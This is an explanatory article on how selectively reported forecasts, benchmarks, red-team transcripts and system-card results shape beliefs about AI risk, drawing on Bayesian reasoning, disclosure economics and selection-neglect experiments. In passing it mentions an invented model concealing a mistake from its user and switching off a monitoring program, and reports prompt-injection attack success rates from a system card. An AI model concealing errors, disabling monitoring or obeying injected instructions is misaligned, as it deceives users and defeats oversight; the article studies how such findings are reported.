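# Selective presentation of forecasts and evaluations in AI risk communication

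## What selective presentation is

Selective presentation means choosing which true results to report and which to leave out based on their content. It is common in law and advertising, but it matters particularly in public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) because few outsiders can test an advanced model themselves. Their beliefs about its abilities and dangers depend largely on results that someone else selected.

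In an invented example, a developer runs twelve tests on a new model before release. Four results look alarming: the model breaks into a practice server, conceals a mistake from its user, explains how to get round a safety filter, and switches off a monitoring program. In five tests it behaves well, such as by refusing a dangerous request. In the other three it makes simple mistakes, such as miscounting a column of figures or losing its place in a spreadsheet. A campaigner for stricter regulation writes about three of the alarming results. The developer announces three of the good ones. A sceptic who thinks the whole field is overrated posts the three simple mistakes. All nine reports are accurate, but each audience could come away with a different impression of the model.

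A filter is the rule, stated or unstated, that someone uses to choose which results to show. The campaigner's filter is roughly "whatever looks dangerous". In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a hired arguer who is legally required to say only true things but may leave out inconvenient facts. With enough facts to choose from, such a person could apparently persuade a trusting listener of any conclusion. Listeners can protect themselves by considering both the fact and the speaker's decision to mention it. *Filtered evidence*, a glossary entry on the web forum LessWrong, uses the term only for evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Selective presentation is slightly broader, since people also choose results because they are surprising or funny, even when they have no hypothesis to promote.

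Nobody can tell from the shown results alone how they were selected. If the company had picked three of its twelve results at random, it would have missed all four alarming ones about a quarter of the time (56 of the 220 possible sets of three). The campaigner's all-alarming set would have come up once in 55 random picks. So the company's choice could be luck and the campaigner's probably isn't, but only someone who knows that there were twelve tests, and how they came out, can work that out. The number of attempts, tests or forecasts from which the shown ones came is called the denominator, which here is twelve.

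### Forecasts, benchmarks, red-team examples and system cards

Arguments about AI draw on three kinds of material. Forecasts are statements about what AI will do and when, often with a date or probability attached. Many exist and they disagree, so a speaker can nearly always find one that supports their argument. Benchmark results are scores on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use them to compare models. Red-team examples come from red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves badly. The search usually yields a transcript or an incident, which shows that a behaviour can occur but not how often.

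Most test results for the leading models reach the public through system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a model at release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for such reporting, note that "model card" and "safety card" are other names for much the same thing, and that developers differ widely in how much detail they give. Anthropic publishes a card with every release and runs most of the tests itself, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A California statute, reproduced on the legal site CounselStack, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. Because the statute asks for summaries, the developer still chooses what to include.

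Even a full card leaves room for argument about denominators. Anthropic describes an automated attacker that tried to slip hidden instructions to Fable 5.1 during coding work, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With one layer of defences switched off, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. It also succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Both figures describe the same experiment, and a person who wants the model to look sturdy will count attempts while a person who wants it to look broken will count scenarios. (Neither is quite about Fable 5.1. A safety filter had diverted 95% of the requests to an older model, and none of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.)

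### Where the choosing happens

Selection can begin while people are still building the tests. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two models of equal ability, A and B, each of which solves half the tasks in a large pool. If a test-builder keeps only the tasks that A solved and B failed, A scores 100% on the resulting benchmark and B scores 0%. The paper makes a milder version of this criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. It says the organisers kept only questions that five particular models all got wrong, which makes any new model look better by comparison with those five.

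Someone then decides which tests to run. Good tests require money and experts' time. Anthropic states that it may skip laborious work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task, for models that do not advance the state of the art. It says these trials are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Skipping them is sensible, and Anthropic discloses the practice, but the decision depends on a guess about what the trials would have found.

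When most people complain of cherry-picking, they mean selection at the publication stage. McCaslin and colleagues mention developers who report danger tests only for versions of a model with safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it may be once users bypass them. Publishers can also select for bad news. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, of September 2026, sets out which examples of misalignment (roughly, behaviour that departs from what developers and users intended) the company will disclose. OpenAI released it with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour from the preceding six months. These reports are not a representative sample of how OpenAI's models behave, and the company does not present them as one.

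It is hard to know how many evaluation results go unpublished. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published test results into one record, counted 101,955 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. That is at most about 3% of the nearly 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark. Most of the gaps must be innocent, since many benchmarks make no sense for many models. But readers can't tell from a gap whether nobody ran the test or someone ran it and withheld a result they disliked.

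Journalists then make their own selection, and a headline has room for only one point. The Irish Times headlined its 2026 coverage of OpenAI's six incidents with a single quotation, *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’*. Reporters can also choose among figures. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.1% for single attempts from a fixed stock of known attacks, and one of 56.87% for a stronger attacker that had trained on the test scenarios, again with most requests diverted to the older model. A reporter could quote either figure accurately. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, argue from simulations that even journalists who try to be fair to both sides of a scientific dispute can mislead the public much as a propagandist would.

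Finally, people can also be selective when they pass on other people's findings. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet in which it stressed findings favourable to smoking and questioned the rest. Weatherall and colleagues use the term "selective sharing" for promoting convenient findings that others produced. They distinguish it from "biased production", in which an industry pays for new studies and publishes only those that suit it.

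Mild filters compound across these stages. In the example of the twelve tests, the developer started with four alarming results and eight others. Suppose that an alarming result is twice as likely as any other to get through each of three stages, which are publication, news coverage and forwarding by readers. The ratio of alarming results to others then becomes 32 to 8, so on average four in five of the results that reach the last reader are alarming.

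### What it is not

In selective presentation, every item shown is genuine, which distinguishes it from fabrication. McCaslin and colleagues' list of industries that misled the public about safety includes an example of each. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data for its diesel cars. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, keeping real findings from patients and doctors.

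Selecting real results can mislead an audience as much as fabricating them. Weatherall and colleagues simulated scientists who test two courses of action, one slightly better than the other, and policy makers who learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sends the policy makers only the real results that happen to favour the worse option. Under many settings, the scientists converge on the truth while the policy makers become almost certain of the opposite. The simulated policy makers take every result at face value and may count the same one twice, so the model is evidence of what selection can do to an unsuspecting audience. Real audiences are sometimes warier. Still, fraud seems unnecessary for misleading an audience, and riskier for the propagandist than selection.

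Framing changes how a fact is worded without changing the fact. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how OpenAI rated the persuasive capabilities of its model GPT-4o. OpenAI rated them "medium" and added that the model "marginally" crossed the line from low. "Medium risk" and "barely above low risk" are two framings of that finding. The text version scored just over the line and the voice version scored under it, so a writer who mentioned only the text result would have gone beyond framing to selection.

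Emphasis lies somewhere between the two. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, criticises Anthropic for quietly reporting, beneath a reassuring headline, several respects in which the new model was less safe than older ones. Anthropic did not omit these findings, but anyone who then quotes only the headline does, which is one reason to separate the stages.

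A summary must also leave things out, which is not objectionable in itself. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on a 319-page system card, openly says that its author skipped parts of the card. Samadi thinks compression stays accountable as long as the reader can retrace the main steps from the task to the result, any threshold the developer applied, the safeguards and the remaining risk. A rougher check is to imagine the results reversed. If the developer in the invented case writes "four of our twelve tests gave cause for concern" and describes one that did and one that did not, it would have written the same kind of sentence if nine tests had gone badly, whereas the campaigner and the company would both have picked different tests.

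Weak testing is also distinct from selective presentation, because if nobody ran a test that could have exposed a problem, there is no result to leave out. Samadi cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks with hidden instructions, which found that testing a defence with stock attacks that aren't adapted to it can create false confidence before anyone writes about the results for the public. McCaslin and colleagues make the same distinction in their standard, which measures how well developers report their evaluations but not how good the evaluations are.

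### Three hard cases

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another commentary on a system card, states that it "focuses on areas of change". This is selective presentation, because whether something changed depends on what the results were. The term describes a practice and does not by itself condemn it. Here, the stated filter lets readers infer that any topic left out is roughly as before. Without that statement, the same omissions could mislead readers, because the dull results in safety testing are very often the ones in which the model behaved well. Leaving them out makes the overall picture more alarming, and the writer may not notice.

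A single example labelled as the worst found is an extreme case of selective presentation, but readers can see from the label how it was chosen. It supports the claim that the behaviour can occur, but no claim about how often. It also needs a count of the conversations searched, because the worst of ten means something quite different from the worst of a million, and if the worst of a million is fairly mild, the example is good news. The label is also easily lost when somebody copies the transcript without the caption, and the next reader then takes the example for typical. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a LessWrong essay that builds on Yudkowsky's, argues that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind" because people who know how the evidence was filtered can correct for it.

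The complete report whose tests were all easy is the hardest of the three cases to classify. The developer ran twelve easy tests and published all twelve. By the definition, this is weak testing, not selective presentation, however comforting the report may be, and demanding to see every result would change nothing. It becomes selective presentation if the developer ran harder tests first and left them out because of their results. The two cases look identical from outside, so a reader who suspects the second needs to know how the developer chose its tests as well as which ones it published. A developer may also avoid a hard test because it can guess the outcome from an earlier model. Strictly, there is no result to hide, but this is close enough to selection to deserve the same suspicion.

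### Who selects, and in which direction

The economist Robin Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's essay, asking what the typical filters are in each area of life, such as among doctors, lawyers and parents. For AI, a first answer is that the filter depends on the speaker's purpose. People who warn about AI have reason to show forecasts with early dates, steep gains on benchmarks and frightening transcripts. People who reassure, such as a company facing regulators or an official defending light regulation, have reason to show refusals and clean safety tests. Sellers have reason to show high scores, while skeptics have reason to show blunders, stalled progress and old predictions that failed.

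People with different interests can use the same evidence. The seller and the person who warns both gain from evidence that a model is powerful, so either could quote Anthropic's statement that its new models show "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". The doubter and the reassurer can both use evidence of weakness, since a weak model is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer has to sell and reassure, often in the same document, so it may select evidence of strength for the chapter on coding and evidence of harmlessness for the chapter on weapons. Outside checks are uneven across these topics. *Evaluation Cards* puts the share of developer-only reporting at 15.1% for benchmarks of agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself, and at 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

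The familiar incentives for researchers favour positive findings. They can lead to publication bias, where a result's direction or significance affects how likely it is to reach readers, and p-hacking, where a researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that gives the wanted result. But in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues also describe researchers who prefer to find no effect. A developer testing its own model for dangerous abilities has a similar incentive to find none.

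Selective presentation does not require bad faith. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes an imaginary city split between two factions, where residents who report too many facts that help the other side lose friends and promotions. Honest residents still say only true things, but they adjust which truths they mention. Because they all adjust in the same direction, a newcomer who compares several residents' accounts finds that they agree and mistakes this for confirmation.

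## What selected evidence should tell an audience, and what people infer from it

Evidence that someone has selected can still inform a careful reader. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds. Take two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2. The reader begins with prior odds, meaning how many times likelier H1 seems than H2 before the evidence arrives, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis:

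posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if H1) / P(evidence if H2)

If the prior odds are even and the evidence is four times as probable under H1, the posterior odds are 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

The hard part of interpreting selected results is deciding what counts as the evidence. The reader has observed that a certain speaker chose to show a certain result, such as a deceitful transcript or a high score. The right question is therefore how probable it was, under each hypothesis, that the speaker would show that result, rather than how probable the result itself was. A very rare result can still be nearly certain to reach the public if someone looks hard enough for it.

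Yudkowsky makes the point with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything. It depends on how the speaker chose what to report. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds, and the three together give 8 to 1 in favour of heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the odds are 16 to 1 against. If the speaker only wanted three heads to report, they would find them 99.7% of the time with the heads-favouring coin and 70% of the time with the other, so the odds are only 1.4 to 1 in favour of heads.

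The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The contestant's best choice depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, switching to door 3 is the better bet. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already found the prize, switching always loses.

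### One bad run in a thousand

Suppose an AI model misbehaves in either 1% or 0.1% of its runs, and a reader considers the two rates equally likely. Someone then publishes the transcript of a bad run.

Suppose a reader gives even odds to a model misbehaving in 1% of runs or in 0.1%, and then sees a published transcript of it misbehaving. If the publisher drew one run at random and would have published it whatever it contained, the transcript is ten times as probable under the higher rate. The odds become 10 to 1, so the reader should be 91% confident that the model misbehaves in 1% of runs.

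If the publisher instead ran the model 1,000 times and searched for a bad run to show, the reader needs to know how likely the search was to find one. That chance is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%, under the higher rate and 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63.2%, under the lower rate. The ratio is 1.58 to 1, so a reader who started at even odds should be only 61% confident in the higher rate, even if the transcript is word for word the same as one published without a search.

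The number of runs searched also determines how much a reader can learn when the publisher shows no bad runs. If the publisher would have shown any bad run, the reader can conclude that the search found none. The chance of finding none in 1,000 runs is 36.8% under the lower rate and 0.004% under the higher one, so this result favours the lower rate by about 8,500 to 1.

| Runs searched | A bad run appears: odds for the 1% rate | Nothing appears: odds for the 0.1% rate |
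|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.6 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 6.7 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 to 1 | about 8,500 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.00005 to 1 | more than 10^39 to 1 |

The more runs someone searches for a bad example, the less finding one should raise a reader's estimate of how often bad runs occur, and the more finding none should lower it. The same reasoning applies to reassuring examples: a company that searches for a good run to show will find one whether the rate of bad runs is high or low, so its transcript should not change the reader's estimate.

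A full count would be far more informative than the example. If the publisher reports that exactly one of the 1,000 runs went wrong, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 840 to 1, since the higher rate should have produced about ten bad runs. Three bad runs would still favour the lower rate, but four would narrowly favour the higher. The same transcript can therefore support either rate, depending on whether the publisher also reports the number of bad runs and the total number of runs.

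Readers seldom know for certain how a transcript was selected, but even a slight suspicion that the publisher searched for it can matter. Suppose a reader thinks it 90% likely that the publisher drew a single run at random and 10% likely that the publisher searched 1,000. The transcript's value as evidence then falls from 10:1 to 1.7:1. The drop is so large because a random draw would rarely turn up a bad run under either rate, so the appearance of one is a strong sign that the publisher searched.

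Inferences from silence are just as fragile, because the figure of 8,500 to 1 assumes that the publisher would certainly have shown a bad run. If there is a one in ten chance that the publisher would have withheld it, silence favours the lower rate by only 4.3 to 1, and if the chance is one in two, by less than 1.4 to 1. A clean report can therefore be very strong evidence if the tester has a reputation for publishing bad news, but may be close to worthless otherwise.

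In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise with each point in a one-sided speech, because each rules out the possibility that the speaker had fewer to make, and fall sharply when the speaker concludes, because that rules out further points. Another commenter added that if lightning struck the speaker before the first argument, the listener should stay at about even odds. How much a listener should infer from the end of a speech depends on why the speaker stopped. Similarly, three examples in a 300-page document suggest that the author had run out, but three in a post with room for only three are little evidence of whether there was a fourth.

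None of this entitles a reader to ignore evidence because someone selected it. A ratio of 1.58 to 1 is small but it isn't 1 to 1, and Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an all-purpose excuse for dismissing whatever one dislikes. He adds that a person who already follows a dispute usually knows their own side's best points, and so has no reason to imagine a hidden stock of fresh ones behind an opponent's argument. The person who most needs the correction is hearing about the subject for the first time, from one side. (Courts try to solve the problem by appointing a second biased speaker.)

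### Why silence could come to mean the worst

If audiences reasoned this way, speakers would know it, and hiding results might no longer help them. Economists have argued that, under the right conditions, only the very worst performer would hide anything. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces this argument to work from the late 1970s and early 1980s, including separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

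Suppose an inspector gives every AI developer a safety score from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely. A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but can't change it, and wants the public to believe it is as high as possible. If every developer withheld its score, the public would assume the average, 5.5, so developers with a 6 or more gain by publishing. The withheld scores then range from 1 to 5 and average 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 publish too. That leaves scores of 1 to 3, which average 2, so developers with a 3 publish. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so developers with a 2 also publish. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so the public can infer that any developer that withholds its score got a 1.

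This process is called unravelling, and it doesn't depend on the starting guess or on there being ten scores. Whenever developers with different scores stay silent, the public values them all at the group's average, so those with the best score have a reason to disclose it. In Milgrom's version, people can report a range instead of a number, but this doesn't help them because a sceptical public reads "at least 4" as 4.

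If the argument held for AI, many disclosure rules would be unnecessary, because a missing test result would be as damaging as a terrible one and withholding it would not help. In practice, though, organizations withhold a great deal. Jin and colleagues point out that most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, even when the city sends them a card to put on the door. Universities advertise the rankings in which they did well, and most groceries carried no nutritional information until governments required it.

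### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling requires results that the public can verify. Without verification, a developer with a score of 2 can announce a 9, the public learns to ignore announcements, and a developer with a real 9 can't distinguish itself from the rest. The public can verify only some of AI developers' results. Outsiders could expose a false score for a public model by rerunning the test, but they can't rerun tests on a version that the developer never released, or on one with its safeguards removed.

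Disclosure must also put little burden on developers. Suppose that publishing is as bad for a developer as losing two points of public esteem. Developers who score 10, 9 and 8 still publish, because their scores minus two are above the initial average of 5.5. The average score of the silent developers then drops to 4, so the developer with a 7 publishes, which lowers the average to 3.5, so the one with a 6 publishes too. The process stops there, because a developer with a 5 would end up at 3 by publishing, which is what the public already thinks of the silent group (1 to 5). Half of all developers stay silent, and the public rates the one with a score of 1 as a 3.

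Publishing detailed results from tests of dangerous abilities can have serious consequences, since the results may help people who would misuse them or attract lawsuits. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a drug company keeps quiet about health risks because of possible litigation, which leads it to withhold good news as well. They also cite a model in which a firm withholds a favourable result because publishing it would make silence harder to explain when a later result is bad. That would give an AI developer a reason not to start publishing safety scores regularly, even when the first one is excellent.

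In the 1980s, the accounting theorist Ronald Dye raised a different difficulty, which is that the public may not know whether there is any result to disclose. In the example, suppose there is an even chance that the inspector never visited a given developer. The silent developers then include both those with poor scores and those with no score, which are average as far as anyone knows. Developers with a 5 or more publish, those with a 4 or less stay silent, and the public estimates a silent developer's score at about 4.6. A developer that scored 1 therefore gains more than three and a half points by saying nothing. Even if only one developer in ten has no score, the estimate is 2.9 instead of 1.

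AI probably fails this condition more plainly than any of the others. The published record has so many gaps with innocent explanations that a withheld score is hard to notice. Jin and colleagues also mention a 1985 theory in which sellers choose not to test their products so that nobody can later demand the results.

The example also assumes that the public knows which results the developer would like to hide. This is obvious for a hygiene grade, but not for a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, because a high score impresses customers and worries regulators. A developer that doesn't report its result might be hiding weakness from customers or strength from regulators. People can't infer the worst result from its silence if they don't agree on which result is worst.

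Finally, the audience has to be sceptical. If people treat a missing score as average, or don't notice that it is missing, low scorers face less pressure to disclose. Jin and colleagues cite a study of films that studios withheld from critics until release. These films tended to be worse, but audiences didn't fully infer this from the lack of reviews. Cinemas, restaurants and universities differ in too many ways for field cases to isolate the audience's reasoning, so economists turned to laboratory experiments.

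### How people read silence

Jin and colleagues turned the unravelling argument into a two-player game. The computer gives the sender a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender either reports it truthfully or skips, and the receiver then guesses the number. Both players know that the receiver earns more for an accurate guess and the sender earns more for a high one. In the main sessions, 324 people played 45 rounds, paired anonymously and at random. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should read a skip as a 1.

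Senders reported more than 90% of the fours and fives and more than 80% of the threes, but only 44.5% of the twos and 11% of the ones. When a sender skipped, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, so it was profitable to hide a two. Senders had a good idea of how receivers would react, but receivers underestimated how many twos and threes senders had reported and therefore overestimated the unreported numbers.

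These receivers still inferred a lot from silence. In extra sessions with 84 people and numbers from 1 to 10, they guessed 3.42 on average after a skip. The hidden numbers actually averaged 2.62, and an audience that inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 5.5. On average, then, the receivers made about 70% of the correction they should have made.

Receivers were also slow to improve. Raising the stakes tenfold did not reduce their percentage losses. Taking turns as sender made little difference, and many people who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were naive about hidden numbers as receivers. Only immediate feedback worked. When the computer told both players the true number after every round, receivers had almost stopped guessing too high by the last 15 rounds. After the 45 rounds, some groups saw summary statistics on how often senders had reported each number, but their guesses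 did not change significantly over five more rounds. Jin and colleagues include the condition in the abstract of the 2021 journal version of their paper, where they say that many receivers are insufficiently sceptical "in the absence of repeated feedback".

Two earlier experiments that Jin and colleagues review, from 1989 and 1999, supported the theory more. Buyers and sellers traded an asset or product of uncertain quality, and the results moved towards unravelling. In the 1989 experiment, buyers competed in an auction. Such competition may curb wishful guesses in a way that reading alone does not, although Jin and colleagues suspect that auctions also introduce biases.

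### Selection neglect

In the disclosure game, a blank message shows the receiver that something is missing. News about AI usually presents some results without indicating that others were left out. Selection neglect is the mistake of treating the evidence one sees as a random sample. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tests for this mistake in people who knew exactly how the evidence was selected.

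Each participant had to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers that agreed with this guess, adding others if there were fewer than three. The instructions explained this rule, and participants had to pass a test on it before starting. A control group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 in place of each hidden low number and a 130 in place of each hidden high one. Anyone could work out these stand-ins from the rule, so the two groups had the same information.

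In one round, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two of the six numbers were missing, and both must have been below 100. Counting each as 70 lowers the estimate to 110, which happened to be the true answer. The median guess was 110 in the control group of 38 people and 120 in the group of 74 who saw only the selected numbers.

Enke measures neglect on a scale where 0 means full correction for the hidden numbers and 1 means averaging the visible ones. Selection raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6 on average, but hardly any participants consistently made a partial correction. Across three versions of the task, 60% of participants were best described by one of two rules, correcting fully or averaging the visible numbers. Among those who followed any rule consistently, the share was 87%. This finding needs some care, because only 53% of participants were that consistent,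 and the rest moved between the two rules. An audience for selected evidence may therefore be a mixture of people who correct for the selection and people who don't notice it, and a poll that reported only the average opinion would hide this split.

Most people could do the sums needed to account for the missing numbers. When Enke asked outright what numbers above or below 100 would average, almost 80% answered correctly. Several variations of the experiment suggest that people neglected the missing numbers because those numbers didn't come to mind. In one, the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so there was no bias to correct, and many participants still ignored the hidden ones. In others, neglect rose when Enke made the visible numbers messier or more numerous, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to work out. The most direct test was a one-line hint telling people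 to pay attention to the numbers they were not shown. It cut median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10 and mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Feedback on six practice tasks had no visible effect, which seems inconsistent with the results of the disclosure game, although that game's 45 rounds offered more chances to learn.

### When people must work out the filter themselves

Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, studied people who had not been told how their evidence was filtered but had all the data they needed to discover it. Over 100 rounds, each participant voted with two computers on whether a company should invest in a risky project or a safe one, and the majority decided. The risky project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. The safe project's payoff changed every round, and participants saw it before voting. They learned whether the risky project was good only in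 rounds when the company chose it.

In both versions of the experiment, the risky project was good a quarter of the time. In one version the computers voted at random, so the projects that went ahead were a fair sample, and a participant who didn't mind risk should have voted for the risky project whenever the safe one paid less than 2. In the other version the computers had some expertise. They always backed a good project and backed a bad one a third of the time, so the projects that went ahead looked much better than average. Someone who trusted the visible record could come to believe that half of all risky projects were good and raise the cut-off to 3.

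The right cut-off in that version was 1, which means never voting for the risky project. Because both computers always backed a good project, a participant's vote could decide the outcome only when the project was bad. Participants could learn this without any theory by looking back at the rounds their own vote had decided and noticing that the risky project had failed every time.

Selection should therefore have pushed the cut-off down, but it went up. In their supplement, Esponda and Vespa report that among participants whose behaviour settled, the average cut-off was 1.90 in the version with random computers (which had 68 participants) and 2.29 in the version with expert ones (which had 66). Only a couple of participants seemed to understand the problem. The rest did less badly than pure neglect predicts because they gave extra weight to rounds in which their own vote had been decisive,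 apparently without knowing why those rounds were special. Little money was at stake, since a participant who ignored the selection completely still earned about 94% as much as one who accounted for it.

*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports an experiment that varied only what participants knew about how the evidence they saw was filtered. Each participant was given a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red. In each of ten periods, the computer drew five balls and put them back. It showed every red ball but only a tenth of the blue ones, and the participant guessed which urn it was. The filter was so strong that even with 10 red balls in the urn, a participant could expect to see slightly more red than blue. With 40, nearly nine in ten of the visible balls would be red.

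Telling people the exact rule removed the bias, but telling them only that some evidence was missing hardly helped. The 62 people who knew the rule picked the highest answer, 60, in 31.3% of their guesses, close to the third of cases in which it was right. Another 62 knew that the computer was showing only some of the five balls, but not how it chose them, and they picked 60 in 53.1% of their guesses. A third group of 62 heard nothing about missing balls and picked 60 in 56.6% of their guesses. The difference between the last two groups was too small to mean anything.

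Even in the fully informed group, only 57% of the guesses matched what a perfect reasoner would have said. The errors no longer leaned one way, but the phrase "no selection neglect" suggests a stronger result than that.

López-Pérez and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were. Confidence rose over the periods and was about the same in all three groups. Many of the uninformed participants grew surer of their guesses even though they were seeing a long run of almost entirely red balls and knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Training in statistics did not help them. Those who did best on a test of reflective thinking tended to be further off, because they applied the wrong assumption more consistently.

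Many of Enke's participants also neglected the rule, even though they knew it. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that complexity explains the difference, as their task is simpler. Enke's results offer some support, since median neglect was zero in the versions with simpler or fewer numbers. A hint worked well in Enke's study but failed with the urns, probably because Enke's participants already knew how to correct for the missing numbers once they remembered them. Participants in the second urn group could remember the missing balls and still not know what colour they were.

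### From urns to news about AI

People who read about AI are usually in the same position as the second urn group. They may well suspect that a company or a campaigner has left things out, but they don't know the rule or the denominator. News readers almost never have the advantages that the fully informed groups had. Enke designed the task to be easy, and so expects selection to be much harder to overcome outside the laboratory.

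Two older studies, which López-Pérez and colleagues summarise, are closer to how people ordinarily read evidence. Fund companies tend to advertise their best-performing funds, and Koehler and Mercer found in 2009 that both expert and novice investors responded to the adverts as if the companies had not selected the funds. In 1980, Hamill and colleagues told people about a single welfare recipient. The story shifted attitudes to welfare recipients in general by the same amount whether the researchers called the case highly typical or highly atypical. This suggests that labelling a frightening AI transcript "worst example we found" may not stop readers from treating it as typical.

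Neglect may be weaker with AI, however, because people know that companies want to sell things and that campaigners want to alarm them, whereas Enke's computer had no motives. The receivers in the disclosure game faced a person with an obvious interest in fooling them, and they corrected for most of it. Some readers probably overcorrect and dismiss everything from a source they distrust, which an experiment with a neutral computer is unlikely to detect. Transcripts are also more vivid than numbers on a screen, and many readers already hold firm opinions. Experiments with actual messages about AI are therefore a better guide to the size of the effect than urn experiments.

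The direction of the error seems more likely to carry over, because neglect appeared in such different tasks and persisted despite tenfold stakes and long practice. The quick feedback that corrected it in the disclosure game is mostly unavailable to readers of AI evidence. Players learned the hidden number within seconds, but someone who reads a selected forecast about AI may wait ten years to find out whether it was right, and someone who reads a selected transcript may never learn what the other runs contained. Readers also have less to gain from being right than the participants did, since nobody pays them for accurately estimating how often a model misbehaves.

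If the urn results do carry over, publishers of examples should tell readers how the examples were selected and how many runs were searched. Readers told only that "these examples are not representative" are in the position of the second urn group, which did about as badly as the group with no warning. If they are instead told "We searched 1,000 runs and this was the only bad one", they can see that bad runs were rare, which is fairly reassuring even when the transcript is frightening.

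## Publication bias and p-hacking in research

Readers of scientific papers, like readers of AI transcripts, see the published results but not the number of attempts behind them. Scientists have worried about this for decades, and in medicine they have been able to measure the problem because a regulator kept a full record of the attempts.

Publication bias affects which results of finished studies reach readers. P-hacking happens earlier, while the researcher is still choosing an analysis. Outcome switching happens when the researcher writes the study up. For example, the plan for a trial may list a depression score after six weeks as the main outcome, while the article presents a different measure that came out better as the main outcome. If journals published every study ever run, publication bias would disappear, but many of the studies could still be p-hacked.

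### How chance produces findings

Suppose a drug does nothing, an assumption that statisticians call the null hypothesis. Patients who take it in a trial will still, by luck, do slightly better or worse than patients on a placebo. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a trial of a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing a false positive.

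Someone who tests twenty useless drugs in separate trials, each with a significance threshold of 0.05, has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of getting at least one false positive. A reader can correct for this by requiring a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. This correction requires knowing how many trials were run, so a reader who sees only the successful one can't make it.

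Ordinary choices during an analysis can do nearly as much damage as running twenty separate tests and hiding nineteen, which few researchers do. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed this with simulated experiments. The basic experiment had 20 people in each group and no real effect, and the imaginary researcher could make certain choices after seeing the data.

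| What the researcher could do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Report either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first test failed | 7.7% |
| Take account of gender in the analysis, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three groups and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Together, the four choices raise the chance of a false positive about as much as running eighteen independent tests. A stricter threshold helps only partly, since at the 1% level the same researcher still gets a false positive 21.5% of the time.

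Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. When the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by birth date, than the others (p = 0.04). The result is absurd, but the data were real and the statistical methods were legitimate.

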